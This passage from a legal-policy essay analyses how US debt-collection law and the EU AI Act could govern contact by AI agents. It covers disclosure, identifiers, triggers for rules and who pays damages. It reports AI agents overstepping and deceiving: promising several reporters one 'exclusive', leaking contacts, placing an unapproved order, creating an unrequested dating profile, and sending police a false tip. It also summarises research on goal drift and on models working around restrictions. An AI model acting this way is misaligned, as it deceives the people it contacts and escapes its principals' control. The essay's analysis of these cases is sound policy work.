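The Act doesn't use "agent" as a legal category, and Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in July, require agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know who has delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.

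This is the closest any of these AI laws comes to the FDCPA's duty to name the creditor, but it may not be enforceable. Article 50(1) itself mentions only that the person is dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose agent says only "I am an AI" could argue that it has complied with the Act.

The duty is otherwise broad under the guidelines. It covers emails and phone calls, even if the AI starts the exchange and the person replies only once. It doesn't cover a simple out-of-office reply, or a message that a person has properly reviewed and sent. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will meet people must design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. The duty also extends to people who answer for a business, so it would protect a shop employee who picks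 up the phone.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under Article 50, but the provider still does. If a man asks an assistant to ring his mother, he doesn't have to tell her that she will be talking to an AI, but the company that provides the assistant has to make it tell her.

Article 50 is harder to apply to open-source software. The guidelines apply it to open-source AI systems but exempt free components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw needs a model from somewhere else, so its developers might argue that it is only a component. If they were right, the duty could fall on whoever combined OpenClaw with a model, and in the Rathbun case nobody could find that person.

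### What US law requires

None of the three state laws in the table would have helped Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun wasn't selling anything or campaigning, and Shambaugh already knew it was an AI. California's law probably wouldn't have covered Chen's email either, because asking for a comment isn't an attempt to sell something or influence the recipient's vote.

Older federal rules, though not written with AI in mind, are more useful for finding the operator. The FCC requires callers using an artificial voice to state at the beginning of the message who is responsible for the call, and to give that party's telephone number during or after the message. The CAN-SPAM Act requires marketing emails to include a valid postal address. A legislature could also require a usable name or address in personal messages from AI agents, which CAN-SPAM mostly does not cover.

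### A commercial reason to hide the AI

Businesses may resist disclosure because it can reduce sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from human staff or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it used the same sales script.

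That figure is a poor guide to sales today, because the experiment took place before most people had talked to a capable AI. More than a billion people now use AI, and even in the experiment, customers with more experience of it reacted less badly. But some penalty may remain, since the Chinese borrowers in the study by Choi and colleagues were less likely to keep promises they had made to an AI caller.

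Even a much smaller loss would give sales and debt collection companies a motive to hide that the caller is a chatbot, and would put competitors that disclose it at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the chatbot later in the call reduced sales less, so a company free to choose would probably wait until the customer was nearly persuaded. Article 50 prohibits this delay by requiring disclosure no later than the first interaction.

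### Identifiers, registration and verified delegation

A spoken or written disclosure is only as reliable as the agent that makes it, and MJ Rathbun couldn't name its operator correctly. Several proposals would therefore have an agent carry evidence that someone else can check.

The simplest is an identifier, like a car's number plate. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that people who deal with it could use to look up information about it. An agent's email to van Rossum might carry a code that his email provider could check with the organisation that issued it. Van Rossum could then send his "Stop." to the issuer, which would know how to reach the operator. The issuer would have to sign the code cryptographically, or a dishonest operator could copy one from somebody else's agent.

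An agent's identifiers need to lead back to the same operator, whichever model writes its messages. If each model company had issued its own identifier, MJ Rathbun's would have changed whenever the operator switched models, and a notice about one identifier might not have affected the next.

Registration would go further by linking the agent to a legally responsible person or company. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which every AI agent has at least one identified legal person behind it. The paper points out that the technical standards agents use to connect to tools and to each other can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under the proposed design, organisations would admit only registered agents, and whoever had the authority to revoke an agent's permission could cut it off.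 A recipient could quote the registration number in a stop notice and know that the notice would reach someone with legal duties.

A register would miss people who want to send unwanted messages, because they won't sign up. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and testing it in practice as an open question. A register would be useful only if email providers, phone companies and sites like GitHub turned unregistered agents away, but they can't always tell an agent from a person. An operator who feared rejection could have the agent pose as a human.

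Verified delegation addresses a different problem, how to prove that a particular principal authorised a particular agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building it on the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Ortiz wants her assistant to ask Northfield for her balance. She logs in with an identity service that Northfield trusts and approves a signed electronic statement that this assistant may request the balance until Friday. The assistant presents the statement, and Northfield's software checks the signature and the date. Ortiz's former husband couldn't obtain such a statement just because he knows her date of birth.

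Verified delegation protects Northfield and Ortiz well because Ortiz wants Northfield to recognise her. It would not have helped Shambaugh, because an operator who wants to stay hidden has no reason to sign anything. Verified delegation is therefore best suited to agents that ask for information or make agreements, and identifiers are best suited to agents that contact strangers.

Shambaugh called for AI to be identifiable, for its owners to be traceable, and for platforms to be required to enforce both. Their enforcement is essential because anyone who runs open-source software can delete the code that attaches an identifier.

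### The cost to anonymity and to open-source users

Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee might use an agent to tell journalists about safety violations, or a tenant might use one to organise neighbours against a landlord. The U.S. Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a law that made everyone who used an AI agent publish their name would face a serious challenge on similar grounds. A central register would also attract hackers, since it would show who runs agents and perhaps what they use them for.

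A relay could preserve much of this anonymity. The issuer would know how to reach the operator but would give recipients only a forwarding address. Shambaugh could send a stop notice there, and the issuer would pass it on to the operator. If the messages continued, the issuer would suspend the agent's identifier. It would reveal the operator's name only under a court order. Regulation F's rule on assumed names is similar in that the collection agency always knows who "Dana Reyes" really is, even though the borrower may never learn.

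The relay would still require the issuer to check identities well enough to recognise an operator it had already suspended. Otherwise, an operator could get a new identifier with a new email address, and suspension would achieve very little. The operator would therefore be anonymous to recipients but not to the issuer. A whistleblower may reasonably not trust an issuer that a court can order to reveal names, and no design removes that risk entirely while still letting an injured person find someone to sue.

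Open-source users would face a different problem. Someone who runs a free model on a home computer has no AI company to supply an identifier and might have to buy one. If only a few large companies could issue identifiers, they would have some say over who may run an agent. The rule should therefore let non-profits and open-source projects issue identifiers on the same terms, and should exempt agents that contact only their own users, such as the one that sent Chris Boyd his daily news digest. An agent that writes to strangers would still need at least a relay.

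The rules could require full registration only from businesses and from operators who want to exceed the daily limit on contacting strangers. The operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun could then have stayed anonymous while the agent proposed fixes to a handful of projects, as long as a message to the relay would reach someone able to switch the agent off.

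## Finding out what the agent is trying to do

A rule on contact by AI agents has to specify which messages it covers, even when everyone knows who runs the agent. The FDCPA's contact rules apply to communication "in connection with the collection of any debt", so whether they cover a message depends on its purpose. The comparison with debt collection fails a second time here, because an AI agent may contact people for a reason that nobody chose or wrote down.

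### How a debt defines the collector's job

The Sixth Circuit's *Jerry Estep v. Manley Deas Kochalski, LLC* (2014) describes two threshold tests in the Act. The sender must be a debt collector, and the communication must be connected with collecting a debt. The letter the Esteps sued over failed the second test, so they lost regardless of what it said.

The same court had explained how to apply that test in *Grden v. Leikin Ingber & Winters PC* (2011). Valentine Grden owed money for medical treatment, and the law firm Leikin had sued him for $678.27. When he phoned to check his balance, an employee told him he owed $1,016.20, and the firm then repeated the wrong figure in writing. The court held that the Act's ban on false statements did not cover either mistake. To be covered, a communication must have "an animating purpose" of getting the debtor to pay, and Leikin had only answered Grden's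 question.

A message can meet this test without demanding money. The court would count a letter that makes a later demand more likely to succeed, such as one telling a borrower to phone the creditor.

The phrase also lets courts judge relevance by asking whether each thing a company does helps it collect the debt. In *Heinz v Carrington Mortg Servs* (2021), the Eighth Circuit held that the phrase did not cover a mortgage company's alleged misrepresentations while it handled a homeowner's request for help with his loan and then sold his home through foreclosure. Another court applied a "common sense inquiry" and excluded a letter that merely acknowledged a borrower's dispute, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court finds letter to debtor is not a debt collection communication* (2023). The three judges who first heard *Hunstein* read the phrase much more broadly. The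 National Law Review quotes their view that "in connection with" means "concerning", which was enough to cover the data sent to a letter vendor. Their opinion did not survive, but the disagreement shows that the phrase has unclear limits even in debt collection. Courts can still argue sensibly about those limits, because every case centres on a debt with an amount, a creditor and a borrower.

A debt also gives the collector's job a natural end. The borrower pays or settles, or the collector gives up. A written dispute pauses the job until the collector verifies the debt. Collectors sometimes continue after the job should have ended, as ProCollect did with Ben, but a settlement leaves a record that someone can check.

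### Tasks without a debt

Kolt discusses a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million through online retail in "a few months". He asks whether the agent may use any platform or whether the instruction has implicit limits, and how often the agent should seek the user's consent.

The people this agent contacts would have similar questions. It might haggle with suppliers, ask strangers to review a product or offer a rival's customers a discount. All of these messages have some connection with making a million dollars, so a rule that copied the FDCPA's phrase would cover everything the agent sent. The task also has no reliable end, because the agent may never reach a million dollars and "a few months" doesn't set a date on which it must stop writing to people.

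Other tasks are as well defined as a debt. If a user asks for a table for four on Friday, the relevant calls are easy to identify, and the task ends when a restaurant confirms. The difficulty comes from how people instruct agents, because the same software can run both kinds of task.

### Instructions, settings and choices

An agent's apparent purpose can come from three sources. The principal's instruction sets the task. The operator's standing configuration determines which accounts and tools the agent can use, what it must never do and when it must ask a person. The agent chooses its own steps, including whom to contact and what to say. A collection agency has rough equivalents in the client's account, the staff manual and the employee's judgement, but these all concern the same debt, whereas an AI agent's three sources can indicate different purposes.

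In March 2026 a reporter at Semafor received a pitch from an agent named Gaskell, which ran on OpenClaw and an Anthropic model. Gaskell was promoting a technology networking event that seven agents were organising, supervised by three people. It had offered several reporters the same "exclusive", a story that a publicist promises to only one outlet. Gaskell refused to name the other reporters because its media list was confidential, but when asked for its raw logs, it handed over their names and some of their emails. Another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, said the agents couldn't tell public conversations from private ones.

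Gaskell's pitch was obviously meant to get press coverage, so a rule that depends on a message's purpose would cover it as easily as a demand for payment. Semafor doesn't report whether anyone told Gaskell to promise exclusives, but the promise served that purpose either way. The leak is harder to cover because it did nothing for the event and happened only because the reporter asked. Under the test in *Grden*, a reply to the recipient's own question falls outside the rule. A law for AI agents that adopted this test would cover an ordinary pitch but miss the disclosure of other people's correspondence.

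Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, gave his OpenClaw agent a much looser instruction. To explore what it could do, he told it to join Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, "and other platforms". According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he hadn't asked the agent to help, and he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

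Luo had his agent join websites, and the agent chose a dating site, which gave its messages a romantic purpose. If someone had complained about a message, Luo could have truthfully answered that he was only testing software. But the recipient would still have had good reason to think the message came from a man who wanted a date.

Even after an incident, it can be hard to tell which choices the agent made. Another popular MoltMatch profile used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* attributes the fake profile to the software. But Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account that already used Chong's photos.

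The false tip to the Philadelphia police had no real purpose. In July 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described an unsolved murder and included a tip form. The model filled it in, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but did not rule out forms.

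The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", its term for working around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well, since the instructions had left a gap and the model had no restriction to work around.

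Nobody at Anthropic wanted the test to help solve a murder or get a reply from the police, but anyone who read the tip would have assumed that its sender wanted to help solve one. The text of a message therefore doesn't reliably show its purpose, and neither does the instruction behind it. A trigger that depended on the instruction would also encourage operators to write vague instructions. A charity could tell its agent to "raise our profile" instead of "ask people for donations", and MJ Rathbun's operator could point out that the agent's job was to fix bugs.

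### Agents that drift from their goals

An agent's purpose may also change while it works. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put language models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximise profit. The models were then pressured, through news and messages from stakeholders, to favour companies with low emissions instead. The researchers scored each model's drift from 0 to 1. If a model had invested its whole budget, the score was the share of the money in stocks that served the wrong goal.

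Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero. The researchers then had the other models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its earlier decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

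Ambiguous instructions were part of the problem for some models. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its prompt made clear that the goal applied to stocks the fund already held as well as new money. In a harder version of the test, most models bought the right stocks with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones.

Agents that contact people can inherit drift in the same way. Suppose a dental clinic's agent is told to confirm appointments, but after hundreds of conversations it starts promoting a payment plan. The clinic's contractor replaces the model with a newer one, which reads the earlier conversations and keeps promoting the plan. The written instruction still mentions only appointments. Menon and colleagues simulated investments rather than conversations with patients, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, so their results don't show how often this would happen.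 But the results are a good reason not to accept an agent's original instruction as proof of what it was doing months later.

Some behaviour doesn't come from the assigned goal. In simulated workplaces, Anthropic found models acting on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. An agent can also cause harm while pursuing its assigned goal. When Anthropic reviewed incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security tests, it found that the models had been trying to solve the assigned exercises throughout.

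### Natural consequences and intent

Section 1692d of the U.S. Code, which bans harassment by debt collectors, uses two standards of fault. The general ban depends on the "natural consequence" of what a collector does, so a court considers how the conduct would ordinarily affect someone. The narrower ban on repeated phone calls requires "intent to annoy, abuse, or harass", so a court has to decide why the collector kept calling.

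Regulation F brings the two standards closer together. Under the CFPB's commentary on the rule, a court assumes that collectors "intend the natural consequence of their actions" when it decides whether one that called too often has rebutted the presumption of harassment. A collector therefore can't succeed just by insisting that it meant no harm. It needs facts about the call, for example that a law required it or that it was part of settling a lawsuit. The CFPB explained in the Federal Register (2020) that such calls usually don't reflect an intent to harass, but it declined to exempt them completely because a collector could still make one with that intent.

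The assumption also works against a collector that has stayed within the numerical limit. Evidence of harassment can then include the person's statements, such as a refusal to pay, and the collector's behavior in earlier calls. If a collector has already sworn at someone, its next few calls will be harder to defend.

Under this approach, a court can determine whether contact was harassment without asking what the AI agent intended, so it doesn't have to examine the model or decide whether software can have intentions. If a collection agency's voice agent calls a borrower seven times in an hour, the court can treat the calls as the agency's own, consider how that many calls affect a person, and assume that the agency intended that effect.

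A court applying the natural-consequence standard still has to consider purpose. The general ban applies to harassment "in connection with the collection of a debt", so the court has to establish what the contact was for before it can consider the consequences. A similar rule for AI agents that aren't collecting debts would need something else to trigger the standard.

Assuming intent is also more reasonable for some operators than for others. A collection agency that sets its software to make seven calls knows about all seven, but Chris Boyd didn't know that OpenClaw would send more than 500 messages. It would be strange to hold that he intended to flood his wife's phone. A legislature could instead drop intent altogether and apply the natural-consequence standard to all repeated contact by AI agents.

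The standard would also need to cover more than harassment. A single invented tip doesn't harass a police department, but its natural consequence is to waste an investigator's time or, at worst, to direct suspicion at an innocent person. A rule for AI agents should therefore forbid messages whose natural consequence is to deceive the recipient about something important. The rule would then cover the false tip without anyone having to explain why the model wrote it.

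### Three possible triggers

A legislature that can't rely on purpose needs a trigger that people can check from the outside. It could cover any unsolicited contact by an AI agent, contact that seeks something from the recipient, or contact after a refusal. Three ordinary tasks show how well each would work:

- An agent phones a restaurant to book a table for four on Friday.
- A job applicant's agent emails an employer, asking it to raise an $88,000 salary offer to $95,000.
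- A reporter's agent emails a former city official with questions about a contract.

A trigger based on unsolicited contact depends on what counts as an invitation. A restaurant publishes its phone number because it wants bookings, so it would be silly to treat a booking call as unsolicited. But if publishing a number or address invites everyone to use it, then a programmer who lists an email address beside some code has invited thank-you notes from AI Village, and a restaurant has invited bots that book tables to resell them. The natural solution is to limit the invitation to its evident subject, so that a restaurant invites calls from people who want to eat there. The law would then have to consider the caller's purpose again, but only to decide whether the call was about eating at the restaurant.

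This trigger wouldn't cover the salary negotiation. The employer made an offer and expects a reply, so the agent could send twelve counter-offers overnight without making unsolicited contact. The trigger would cover the reporter's email, since reporters mostly approach people who haven't invited them. Requiring the agent to identify itself would do no harm in the reporter's case, and would have helped Nathan Calvin when "Michael Chen" wrote to him. A strict limit on contact hours could do harm, because the official might prefer a call at 10 p.m. to reading an article the next morning that leaves out his side.

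"Contact that seeks something" is the closest substitute for the FDCPA's phrase, since a collector seeks money. It would cover all three tasks, because the agents are trying to get a table, $7,000 more a year and some information. But it is too broad for the restaurant, which benefits from the contact as much as the caller does. A weekly limit could stop an agent from asking about Saturday after it had asked about Friday. Covering only requests for money would solve that problem but would also exclude the reporter's case.

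This trigger misses messages that ask for nothing, including thank-you notes and abuse. An operator could exploit that gap by having its agent send a friendly note first and a sales pitch three days later. The reasoning in *Grden* would help because it covers a message that prepares the way for a later demand. The operator's records would often show that it had scheduled both messages together.

A refusal is the easiest trigger to apply, because the recipient supplies it and nobody has to work out what the agent wanted. But it can be hard to tell what the person has refused. "We're full on Friday" doesn't mean that the restaurant never wants another call. In a salary negotiation, "we can't go higher" is often an opening position. Under the FDCPA, a refusal to pay ends all contact. If the same rule applied to salary negotiations, an employer could end one with its first "no". The rule works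 for a charity's agent that approaches a stranger, but it shouldn't apply to a negotiation that both sides have entered. Similarly, an official who tells a reporter "no comment" may still want a chance to respond to a damaging document that turns up a week later.

The refusal trigger can't prevent a first message, and it does nothing for people who never reply. When the CFPB let people opt out of collectors' emails and texts, commenters warned that someone who fears a scam may be reluctant to click a link or answer an unknown sender, and that some older people may find even a simple opt-out hard to use, according to the Federal Register. The CFPB replied that the opt-out was only one of several protections in the rule. A law for AI agents would also need protections besides the refusal trigger.

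Applying the triggers to real incidents shows how little they overlap:

| Incident | Unsolicited contact | Seeks something | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskell's pitch to reporters | Yes | Yes, press coverage | No |
| Any message from Luo's agent to a possible match | Doubtful, since people join a dating site to meet others | Yes, a date | No |
| The false tip to the Philadelphia police | Doubtful, since the page invited tips | Doubtful, since nobody wanted a reply | No |
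| AI Village's thank-you emails | Yes | No | Only after a reply such as "Stop." |

A legislature can choose different triggers for different duties. Any agent that makes unsolicited contact should have to identify itself and limit how many strangers it approaches, because these duties matter whatever the message is about. The limits on asking for money or agreement at night should apply whenever an agent seeks something, including in a negotiation the recipient has agreed to. The duty to stop should begin when the recipient refuses. The bans on harassment and deception should apply whenever an AI agent contacts a person.

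### Giving an agent's task an end

These triggers would identify the messages a rule covers, as the debt does in the FDCPA, but unlike the debt, they wouldn't show whether a message belongs to the agent's task or when the task is over. An operator could show both by keeping a short record of whom the agent may contact, about what and until when. For the restaurant booking, the record might list five restaurants and a stopping point, either when one confirms or at 6 p.m. on Friday. The software could draft the record from the user's request for the user to approve.

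A separate program could then compare each outgoing message with the record. If the record covered only appointments, the dental clinic's agent couldn't promote a payment plan, however many earlier sales conversations it had read. Luo's agent would have had to ask him before joining a dating site, because "other platforms" doesn't name one. Anthropic's test used random webpages, so nobody could have listed the recipients in advance. Under a rule like this, the model could have read the page about the murder but couldn't have submitted the form.

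Operators would be tempted to write "anyone who might be interested, until further notice" in the task's record. To prevent this, the law could require an end date within, say, thirty days, after which a person would have to renew the task. If the record didn't name the recipients or describe them narrowly, the ordinary daily limit on contacting strangers would apply.

The record would make agents somewhat less useful. An agent that found a helpful supplier nobody had thought of would have to wait for permission to write to it. Someone using a personal assistant could give permission by tapping a button on a phone, but a company with thousands of agents would need staff to review the requests, or would have to plan its campaigns more carefully in advance. This burden is easiest to justify when an agent approaches strangers. A company writing to an existing customer about an order already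 has a subject and an end, much as a collector does with a debt, and shouldn't need a separate record for every delivery.

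## Who pays when an AI agent breaks a contact rule

The FDCPA depends heavily on lawsuits by the people collectors contact. In 1977, when Congress set the amounts these people can win, a company could break the rules only as fast as its staff could dial or write. An AI agent removes that limit, so the same amounts deter much less.

### What a collector owes

Under section 1692k, a collector that breaks the Act must compensate the person for any actual losses, such as wages lost after a call to an employer. A court may add up to $1,000, depending on how often and how persistently the collector broke the rules, what it did and how far it acted on purpose. A collector that loses must also pay the person's court costs and a reasonable lawyer's fee. Few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000. If someone sues in bad faith and to harass the collector, the court can order them to pay the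 collector's legal fees.

Congress has never raised the $1,000 limit. The US consumer price index averaged 60.6 in 1977 and about 322 in 2025, so the original limit was worth roughly $5,300 in 2025 prices. The limit also doesn't rise with the number of calls. Once an agent has made one unlawful call to Maria Ortiz, another hundred add little to the amount owed, except that a judge may award closer to the maximum.

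In a class action, each named plaintiff can receive up to $1,000. Everyone else shares at most $500,000 or 1 per cent of the collector's net worth, whichever is less, plus any actual losses. If a start-up worth $200,000 used AI agents to unlawfully call 100,000 people, they would share at most $2,000, or two cents each, on top of any actual losses. Net worth was a fair guide to how much harm a company could do in 1977, when one that small could hardly have called 100,000 people. It no longer is, so a rule for AI agents should base the cap on the number of people contacted.

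The TCPA has the opposite problem. At $500 a call, the start-up would owe $50 million, far more than it could ever pay.

A person has one year to sue under the FDCPA. In *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the year normally starts when the violation happens, even if the person learns of it later. This works for phone calls, which the recipient notices at once. But a person could miss the deadline if an agent tells a debtor's brother about her debt and he doesn't mention it to her for 18 months, or if the recipient spends the year trying to trace the operator. For AI agents, the year should start when the person could reasonably have discovered both the violation and whom to sue.

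### Who can sue in federal court

Richard Hunstein, who objected to a collector's use of a letter vendor, lost because of *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer saw the mark on Sergio Ramirez's report and refused to sell him a car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people.

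The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people with a false match in their TransUnion files could claim damages for it, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. No business had seen the error in the other 6,332 files. The majority compared those people to someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

Unwanted calls and texts usually meet this test, because courts compare them to an intrusion on someone's privacy. The full Eleventh Circuit held in *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023) that a single unwanted text is enough. Emails are less certain, because a court might ask how an email harmed someone who was asleep when it arrived. Richards (2026) reports in *United Check Recovery Bureau sent emails to consumers at illegal hours* that Andersen Jan filed a class action against the company on 15 September 2026 over collection emails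 allegedly sent outside the permitted hours.

The same question would arise if an agent didn't say that it was an AI or who it worked for. A recipient who relied on the omission, for example by agreeing to pay, could point to a loss, but one who hung up probably couldn't.

The consumer advocacy group NCLC advises lawyers to consider state courts, which may be more flexible, when a federal court might reject an FDCPA case for lack of harm. A law on AI agents should also allow suits in state court. Otherwise, many of its disclosure duties will be enforced only if a government agency has the time.

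### Enforcement in late 2026

The CFPB is a weak candidate to enforce contact rules for AI agents. In April 2025 its chief legal officer told staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more enforcement to the states, and its July 2026 agenda is largely deregulatory. The agency had received about 207,800 complaints about debt collection in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, according to Mondaq's *CFPB releases annual report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*.

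States have been more active. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that a new medical debt law in the District of Columbia took effect without the mayor's signature. In September 2026, New York's attorney general obtained more than $1 million for customers of two car dealerships, plus $700,000 in penalties, over deceptive fees. Although that case did not involve AI or debt collection, it relied on general laws against deceptive business practices, which would also apply to a company whose AI agent lied to customers.

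Private lawsuits are the most active part of the system. People filed 4,534 FDCPA suits in 2025, a third of the 13,620 consumer suits counted in JD Supra's *December 2025 Litigation Update*. The monthly pace has since risen slightly, to 407 suits in May 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *May 2026 consumer litigation filings*. In September, filings under both the FDCPA and the TCPA fell from the month before.

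TCPA cases are fewer but much larger. TCPAWorld's *NUMBERS DON’T LIE* (2025), from a defence law firm's blog, reports that 76.4 per cent of TCPA suits in 2025 were class actions, against 4.7 per cent of FDCPA suits. The TCPA's lack of a cap on damages probably explains the difference. TCPAWorld's *APRIL TCPA FILINGS OFF THE CHART* (2026) reports that lawyers filed 255 TCPA class actions in April 2026, the most in any month to date. The total for January to July was 1,371, up from 1,250 a year earlier, although TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026) suggests the rise may have peaked.

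These figures reflect which cases are worth a lawyer's time, not how often companies break the law. About 44 per cent of the people who filed consumer suits in December 2025 had sued before. Defence lawyers treat such numbers as a sign of frivolous litigation, but the numbers could equally mean that most people with a good claim never sue, and that a small group who know the law do much of the enforcing.

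Lex Machina, a legal analytics company, found that federal consumer protection cases reached a ten-year high in 2025 and expects AI tools to prompt more of them, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Some cases already concern AI callers. A proposed class action in Texas accuses a Michigan law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients for injury lawsuits (Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*). The defendants are the firms that allegedly wanted the clients, which suggests that plaintiffs will sue the principal when they can identify it.

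### Dividing the cost of one call

Suppose Calder Capital hires Northfield Services to collect Ortiz's debt, and Northfield uses a voice agent that it licenses from a developer. Ortiz sends Northfield a stop notice. The agent calls her the next week anyway and asks for money.

Northfield is liable under the FDCPA because it is a hired collector. Calder may also be liable if its main business is collecting debts it has bought. The FDIC's manual for bank examiners says that such a company remains a debt collector when it hires an agency to do the collecting, and some courts have held such companies responsible for the agency's violations. If the hospital had kept the debt and hired Northfield itself, the hospital would probably owe Ortiz nothing under the FDCPA. The TCPA covers more of the companies that hire others to make calls. The FCC decided in 2013 that a company can be liable, under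 the ordinary rules of agency law, for unlawful calls that a telemarketer makes for it.

Agency law also puts some of the cost on a human agent who exceeds their authority. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight and spends $150. The agent has to cover the extra $50. Software can't pay, so somebody else has to bear the whole cost.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer who had received wrong information about a discount fare from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

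Ortiz can't tell why the call went out. The best rule would let her recover the full amount, once, from either Northfield or Calder, and leave the companies to settle the rest among themselves:

| Why the agent called after the stop notice | Who should bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|
| Northfield never added Ortiz to its suppression list | Northfield |
| Calder told Northfield to ignore refusals | Calder and Northfield |
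| The developer's update switched off the check against the list | The developer |

The rule in the last row would often fail in practice, because software contracts commonly limit what a developer must pay. A small agency could have to pay the whole amount for a fault it couldn't have found. A legislature could make such limits unenforceable when the developer advertised the check as a way to comply with the law.

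Personal assistants need a different split of liability. If Google's system calls a shop again after the owner has refused further calls, Google should pay, since the user had no way of knowing about the refusal. The user should pay only for deliberately getting around a refusal, for example by giving the assistant a false description of the task. With a free tool like OpenClaw, the person who runs it is usually the only one who can prevent a violation, so that person should normally be liable.

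### When the developer should pay the recipient

Section 1692j, the Act's rule on deceptive collection forms, is a precedent for making a toolmaker pay. Before 1977, some firms sold creditors letters printed with the name of a collection agency that wasn't collecting the debt. Creditors sent the letters themselves, and debtors thought an outside agency had taken over. Under a more recent edition of the Code, reproduced on govinfo, a firm that knowingly supplies such forms owes the debtor the same damages and legal fees as a debt collector that violates the Act.

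The closest modern case would be a developer that sells lenders a voice agent preset to introduce itself as "National Recovery Bureau". The developer wrote the false name and knows its purpose. A court might still hesitate to call a spoken script a "form", so a new law should mention software and voices.

But section 1692j applies only to a supplier that knows its form "would be used" to create this one false belief. It doesn't cover calls at night, harassment or telling a neighbour about a debt. And a company that provides a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses rarely knows what any one of them will do with it. If Northfield told such a model to pose as a court official, the model's developer would almost certainly not be liable under the section.

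Dropping the knowledge requirement would be a mistake. If developers had to pay for every customer's misuse, they would need to read every customer's conversations or refuse to serve debt collectors. Reading the conversations would reduce Ortiz's privacy, and refusing service would send collectors to models whose developers watched them less.

A better rule would treat a complaint as the source of the developer's knowledge. If Ortiz or a regulator reported Northfield's agent to the developer with a recording, the developer would have to investigate that conversation. If it found the report accurate and kept supplying the service unchanged, it would be liable for later violations of the same kind. This duty could apply only to developers that host the model or can cut off a customer, so it would not cover OpenClaw's developers.

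### India's rule for lenders

In August 2022, the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates the country's banks, issued a circular reminding lenders that they are ultimately responsible for work they outsource, including the actions of their recovery agents. It told lenders to ensure that neither they nor their agents harassed borrowers, intruded on the privacy of borrowers' relatives and friends, or called about overdue loans before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m.

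The Reserve Bank can enforce this by restricting the lender's business. In September 2022, a tractor ran over and killed a pregnant woman in the state of Jharkhand as recovery agents were taking it from her family. Within days, the Reserve Bank barred the lender, Mahindra & Mahindra Financial Services, from using outside agents for recovery. It lifted the ban in January 2023, after the company promised tighter controls.

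Such a ban costs a large lender far more than $1,000, and the lender can't avoid it by hiring a contractor with no assets. The approach would suit banks, insurers and phone companies that use AI agents. It would also end an odd result in US law, where a hospital is liable for its own AI agent's calls under some state laws but can often avoid the FDCPA by hiring Northfield.

India's approach is less useful when the principal has no licence to lose. Sage didn't need anyone's permission to run AI Village, and a private user who asks an assistant to book a table can't supervise it as a bank supervises a contractor. A ban on using agents also doesn't compensate the people they have already harmed. India's approach therefore works best as an addition to private lawsuits, for businesses that a regulator already supervises.

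### Errors that nobody intended

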